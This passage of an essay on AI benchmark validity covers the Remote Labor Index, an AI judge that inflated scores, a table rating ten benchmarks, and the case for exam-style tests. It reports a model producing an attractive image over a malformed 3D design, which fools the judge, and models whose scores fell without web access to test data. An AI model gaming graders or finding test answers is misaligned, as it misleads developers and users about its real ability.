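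Three evaluators compare each AI product with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether the AI product is at least as good and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but a product could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

This comes much closer than a unit test to measuring what users accept. But the evaluators are not the clients, and they spent an average of only 11 minutes on each judgment. They agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but almost all the work failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 3 per cent of products at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work becomes more complex.

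In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026, the best agent was Claude Fable 5, which completed 16.1 per cent according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8 per cent for the same model. The difference probably comes from missing projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Completing 35 of 218 projects gives 16.1 per cent, and completing 38 of 240 gives 15.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 21 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3.

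Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the original agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50.

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. It set the judge's threshold so that its average for four earlier models matched the human evaluators', then used it on two newer models:

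| Projects accepted, in per cent | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The AI judge scored GPT-5.5 about 15 points higher than the earlier models, while human evaluators scored it 3 points higher. The other 12 points came from a wider gap between the AI judge's scores and the human scores, although the projects were the same and nobody had necessarily trained a model to score well with this judge. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model of the room was malformed. A judge that can't operate the design software will miss this flaw, so training toward the AI judge's verdicts might improve the pictures without improving the designs.

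The judge still ranked the models almost as the human evaluators did, so it may be useful for choosing between them, but it was a poor measure of how much work they could do.

The results also show that findings about programming may not hold for other work. Models usually fail more often on coding tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the freelance projects. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

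### Ten benchmarks and three conditions

No known census of AI benchmarks applies all three conditions. Bean and colleagues recorded where benchmarks got their items and how they scored answers, but not whether developers' gains carried over to new items. Wang and colleagues compared benchmark tasks with jobs, but did not check scores against what users accept. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) instead examines whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree with other measures of the same ability and differ from measures of other abilities.

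A larger sample of judged work is feasible. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks derived from O\*NET. They included only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so their sample leaves out much of what workers do.

The table below applies the three conditions to ten well-known tests. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the test's design rather than taken from a source.

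| Benchmark | Are the items drawn from users' work? | Are fresh items supplied? | Does the score record what users accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | No: exam questions | No\* | No: answer key\* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No: exam questions | No: fixed main set\* | No: answer key\* |
| OSWorld | Partly: everyday computer tasks, but not in users' mix\* | No\* | No: a program checks the result\* |
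| SWE-bench Verified | Yes, for 12 Python projects | No | No: automated tests |
| CursorBench | Yes, from Cursor's own engineers | Yes, every few months | Partly: AI graders, checked against live use |
| Arena | Yes, from volunteers | Yes, continually | Yes, but only their first impression |
| CASP | Yes: proteins that laboratories are studying\* | Yes, every two years | Partly: distance from the measured structure\* |
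| FrontierMath Erdős | Yes: open problems\* | No: solved problems drop out\* | Yes: a checked proof\* |
| GDPval | Partly: experts' versions of their own work | No, but most tasks are private\* | Partly: other experts compare it with a professional's work\* |
| Remote Labor Index | Yes, mostly: past freelance projects | No, but most are private\* | Partly: evaluators take the client's view\* |

Only Arena gets three yeses, but the GPT-4o update showed how badly immediate approval can mislead a developer. CursorBench and CASP come close for users whose work resembles the benchmarks' items. FrontierMath Erdős needs no new items if the goal is to solve the specific problems it contains.

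GDPval and the Remote Labor Index keep most of their items private, which makes memorization less likely but doesn't prevent a developer from choosing among models by their scores. OpenAI has all of GDPval's tasks and tests its own models on them. Both benchmarks let models search the web, where they may find answers. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* cites a study in which some models' scores on question-answering tests fell by 15 per cent when they lost access to a website containing some of the test data. The Remote Labor Index blocks websites known to show its projects, though copies may exist elsewhere. GDPval's tasks can also become easier over time. About 5 per cent assume a date that has passed, so a model asked to forecast the energy market for early 2025 can now look up what happened.

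Several of these ten tests were chosen because they come closer to real work than most benchmarks do, so the table probably has a higher proportion of yeses than a random sample of benchmarks would.

### The defence of exams

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Their builders offer them as signs of knowledge and reasoning, so it would be unfair to fault them for not sampling anyone's work. Several of the people who built Humanity's Last Exam, including Alice Gatti and Long Phan, also worked on the Remote Labor Index, a sample of paid work, so they evidently thought such a sample was still needed alongside an exam.

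A sign such as an exam can be useful because it can test knowledge that matters in many jobs, including jobs nobody has yet thought of giving to a model. An exam is also quick to mark, while each GDPval comparison takes an expert more than an hour. And a sign may predict performance about as well as a sample does, as aptitude tests did in the 1984 review of staff selection.

But a developer who defends an exam as only a sign of the wider ability can't also argue that training toward it is harmless because its questions are the task. Practice can weaken the connection between the score and that ability, as with MMLU's lettered options and McClelland's example of verbal analogies.

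In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues contrasted models' rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning with their near-total failure on freelance projects. This contrast is weaker evidence against such tests than it seems, because many of the projects required video editing or 3D design, which a science exam isn't meant to predict. The exam might still have ranked the models correctly.

Reiter would rather measure what happens when people use a model, for example by comparing software developers' productivity with and without it. He admits that such experiments are very rare, and they are also slow and each cover only a particular tool and group of users. But a model's developers could run one before and after training on exam-style questions to see whether users gained anything from the higher score.
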